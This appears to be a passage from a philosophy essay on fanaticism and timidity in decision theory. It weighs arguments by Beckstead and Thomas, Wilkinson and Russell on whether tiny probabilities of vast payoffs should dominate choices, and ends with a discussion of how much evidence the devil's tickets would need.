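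A redesigned mechanism could save 10,000 lives but have a 1% failure rate, saving 999 lives when it fails. This adds a 9.9% chance of saving 9,000 more people and a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer. A second redesign could save 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. Each later version saves ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails. After 1,000 redesigns, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every redesign was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original, which contradicts the theory. A defender of the theory must say that at some stage a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer person outweighed a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

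A ceiling on value can also lead an agent to favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a past as good as the present but can't rule out a conspiracy to conceal its horrors. The inhabitants can choose an act that gives everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are accurate, or one that gives a few people a similar benefit if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are accurate, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. An agent with a ceiling may therefore choose the act that could benefit only a few, even though the conspiracy theory is almost certainly false.

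*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) objects to ceilings mainly because they make an agent judge the same trade differently at different scales. The first and ninth trades both offer ten times the payoff for a 1% lower chance, yet an agent with a ceiling of a million accepts the first and refuses the ninth. A defender of ceilings will say that scale should matter. That is a good answer for money, because a rich person gains less from another dollar. It is harder to defend when the payoffs are lives, because each life seems to matter as much as the last.

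### Whether a vague or gradual line avoids the cost

Nicholas Smith defends ignoring some small probabilities, partly because real agents can't calculate every probability exactly. He argues that a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero should therefore also let them ignore outcomes with a probability below some small margin ε. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin for the same reason. If an agent may ignore probabilities below ε, she should also be allowed to ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until she may ignore everything. Smith could insist that only the original rule gets a margin, but he would then have to explain why agents must be precise at ε but not at zero.

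A defender of a vague cutoff need not name an exact number, but she must still refuse one of the trades. Suppose her cutoff lies somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, and there is no fact about where. However she makes it precise, she must refuse some trade between the 1,375th and the 2,062nd, and in that trade, losing 1% of a minute chance outweighs any payoff. So it is definitely true that such a trade exists, even if it is indefinite which one it is. Beckstead and Thomas suggest in a footnote that a vague threshold might match our uncertainty about which long shots are objectionable. It may, but that does not make the refusal easier to justify.

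A gradual line does better, at least when it is a ceiling, because it avoids a sudden drop in value. For the agent with a ceiling of a million, the ninth trade would lower her expected utility by only about 0.1%, so refusing is a close decision. With a cutoff of one in a billion, the refused trade would reduce the ticket's value from about 10^2052 units to zero. But the ceiling still has the defining drawback of timidity, because no payoff would persuade the agent with the ceiling to make the ninth trade.

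The alternative is to discount small probabilities gradually. An agent might square every probability, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as one in a million. But each trade in the chain would still multiply the value of her ticket by 10 × 0.99², or about 9.8, so she would accept them all. Any weight above zero has the same weakness, because a large enough payoff will compensate for it. If the weight shrinks smoothly to zero at some probability, no payoff counts at that probability, but a large enough payoff can still have any value just above it. When payoffs have no limit, a gradual discount therefore either fails to stop the chain or ends in a sharp line.

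An agent who relies on a ceiling also has to be certain that it is correct. Suppose she gives 99% of her confidence to the curve with a ceiling of a million and 1% to a utility function that counts every unit in full. She measures both on the same scale and takes their weighted average. At the ninth trade, the payoff according to the unbounded function rises from 10^8 to 10^9 units. Weighted at 1%, that gain is still about nine million, which is more than anything at stake under the ceiling, so she accepts this trade and every later one. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version, in which any confidence in a reckless theory makes an agent reckless if she handles uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility. She can avoid this by following whichever theory she finds most probable, but then she gives the others no weight.

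### A gamble better than any of its prizes

A reckless agent takes every trade, but she has to give up the seemingly obvious principle that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble for which recklessness, combined with only modest further assumptions, violates this principle.

Recklessness implies that a 1/2 chance of some larger payoff is better than a sure payoff of 1. For someone who maximizes expected payoff, 3 is large enough. Recklessness also implies that a 1/4 chance of some payoff, such as 13, is better than a sure 3, and that a 1/8 chance of some payoff, such as 105, is better than a sure 13. Repeating this step without end gives a series of payoffs that can be combined into a single gamble, with a 1/2 chance of 3, a 1/4 chance of 13, a 1/8 chance of 105, and so on.

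One of this gamble's prizes is 13. The gamble is better than a sure 13, because it includes a 1/8 chance of 105, which is already better, and its other prizes can only add to its value. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so the gamble is better than any of its prizes, and whatever the agent won, she would want to exchange it for another play.

Lin's wasted trip to swap her St Petersburg ticket and Christiano's lottery that is better than itself both come from unbounded utilities. The construction here doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, so the agent can't avoid the problem just by adopting another reckless theory.

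Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build an extremely good society or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its people are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they grow surer it will fail, because they never become completely sure.

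Wilkinson thinks people shouldn't trust their instinctive dislike of long shots. In one study he cites, participants wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. These findings are a fair reason to distrust a feeling that 4 chances in 100,000 are the same as none. But they don't answer the problem of the gamble that is better than its prizes, because that problem doesn't depend on anyone's feeling for small numbers.

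### Distant galaxies and the ancient Indus Valley

Another argument against timidity starts from the idea that events an agent can't affect shouldn't determine which of her options is better. Suppose a modest project has a 0.1% chance of creating 1,000 happy lives, and a grand project has a 9.9% chance of creating a vastly larger number, *N*. The grand project would create more lives and is much more likely to succeed, so it is clearly better.

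Now suppose that a distant galaxy, which neither project can affect, will contain 1,000 happy lives if and only if the grand project would succeed. The table gives the total number of lives.

| | 9.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| With the modest project | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| With the grand project | 1,000 + *N* | 0 | 0 |

The modest project gives a 10% chance that 1,000 lives will exist, and the grand project gives a 9.9% chance of a vastly larger number. If, on a timid theory, a larger payoff can't make up for that loss of probability in the raffle, it can't here either, so the theory implies that the grand project isn't better. Without the distant galaxy, the theory would have implied that the grand project is better.

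In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that the principle behind this argument can't be right in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let *W* be a St Petersburg gamble in which coin tosses determine the number of happy lives: 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let *X* and *Y* be lotteries with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each case: 1, 3, 7 and so on. *W* is clearly better than either. If events elsewhere don't matter, *W* both nearby and in a distant galaxy must be better than *X* nearby and *Y* in that galaxy.

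An extra coin toss links the results of *X* and *Y* to the result of *W*. If the coin lands heads, *X* creates 1 life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many lives as *W*. If it lands tails, they swap. This gives *X* and *Y* the right probabilities. For example, *X* creates 1 life half the time and 3 lives a quarter of the time. Together, *X* and *Y* always create twice as many lives as *W*, the same as two copies of *W*. Two copies of *W* would therefore have to be better than themselves.

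The principle is still consistent if it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this limited version still supports recklessness. Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to accept the limited version that isn't equally a reason to accept the general one. He is right that the general version's failure should make us less confident in the limited one, but the projects in the table are much simpler than his lotteries, and the timid verdict about them remains strange.

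Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns uncertainty about history. Suppose an agent isn't a fanatic and thinks some long shot is no better than a modest sure good, however much the long shot promises. As in Tarsney's argument, enough uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world can make the long shot dominate the sure good. So if she is uncertain enough about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, she must prefer the long shot. But if she spent years finding out, she would conclude that the long shot was no better, whatever she learned. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational for her to hold a preference that she knows this research would remove.

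Russell replies that fanatics do the same. A fanatic can face a gamble that is better than all of its prizes, and a second, independent gamble of the same kind with slightly larger prizes. The second is better, but once its result is known, it is worth only some finite prize, and the first gamble, still unplayed, is better than that. So the fanatic prefers the second gamble even though she knows she would lose that preference whatever the result. Wilkinson can't dismiss this as a puzzle about infinity, because his argument also needs an uncertain background with infinitely many possible values.

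In both disputes, Russell finds that the principles in their general form count against fanaticism, while restricted versions, with some further assumptions, support it. He doesn't claim to know which side is right, and says every consistent view is strange. This is a reason not to treat either the mugger's arithmetic or a ceiling on utility as established.

### How much evidence the tickets would need

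The argument assumes that the devil's tickets have their stated probabilities of working, so a rule about evidence can't settle which trade to refuse. The rule applies earlier, when the agent asks whether a ticket for 10^1000 years could really have 4 chances in 100,000 of working.

A probability that small is easy to produce, since it is roughly the chance of tossing 14 or 15 heads in a row, but it is much harder to have good reason to expect such a payoff if the heads come up. Suppose the agent's prior for a payoff of *N* is 1/*N*. The last payoff then has a prior of 10^(−1000), and raising it to 4 in 100,000 takes a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10^995, or 3,307 bits of evidence. If she has one chance in a million of being deceived, her evidence can't exceed about 20 bits, which would leave the probability near 10^(−994). On these assumptions, her evidence could support the stated probabilities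 of the first four trades but not the fifth.

By the later trades, she expects a payoff ten times as large to be ten times less probable, whereas the devil says it is only 1% less probable. Each further trade therefore requires another 3.3 bits of evidence. If he doesn't provide that evidence, she can refuse without being timid, because she has no reason to think the trade is an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that such doubts may influence people's intuitions. When stakes are enormous and probabilities minute, people naturally worry about trickery, hallucination or faulty evidence, even in a story that rules them out. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that reckless behaviour might be reasonable in a perfectly clear case. Some of the reluctance to take the last ticket probably comes from a sensible suspicion that nobody could honour it.

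For the same reason, recklessness doesn't by itself commit anyone to paying Bostrom's mugger. The probability that he will deliver needn't stay fixed as he promises more. A finite prior expectation protects a reckless agent as it does anyone else, and it also means that she never expects to face a St Petersburg gamble over her own payoffs. But her theory of which gambles are better must still rank St Petersburg gambles, and Russell's contradictions concern that ranking.

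Wilkinson's opening example has the same gap between probability and promised payoff. A donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative research that might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that the research is better even if its chance of success is as low as one in 10^100. That follows if the payoff is infinite. If it is finite, the donor needs to know whether the chance would stay at one in 10^100 as the promised number of lives grew, and the case for fanaticism gives her no reason to think it would.

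If the devil supplied all 3,307 bits, doubt about the ticket would no longer be a reason to refuse it. The agent would have to decide whether a 4-in-100,000 chance of 10^1000 happy years is worth more than one year for certain.
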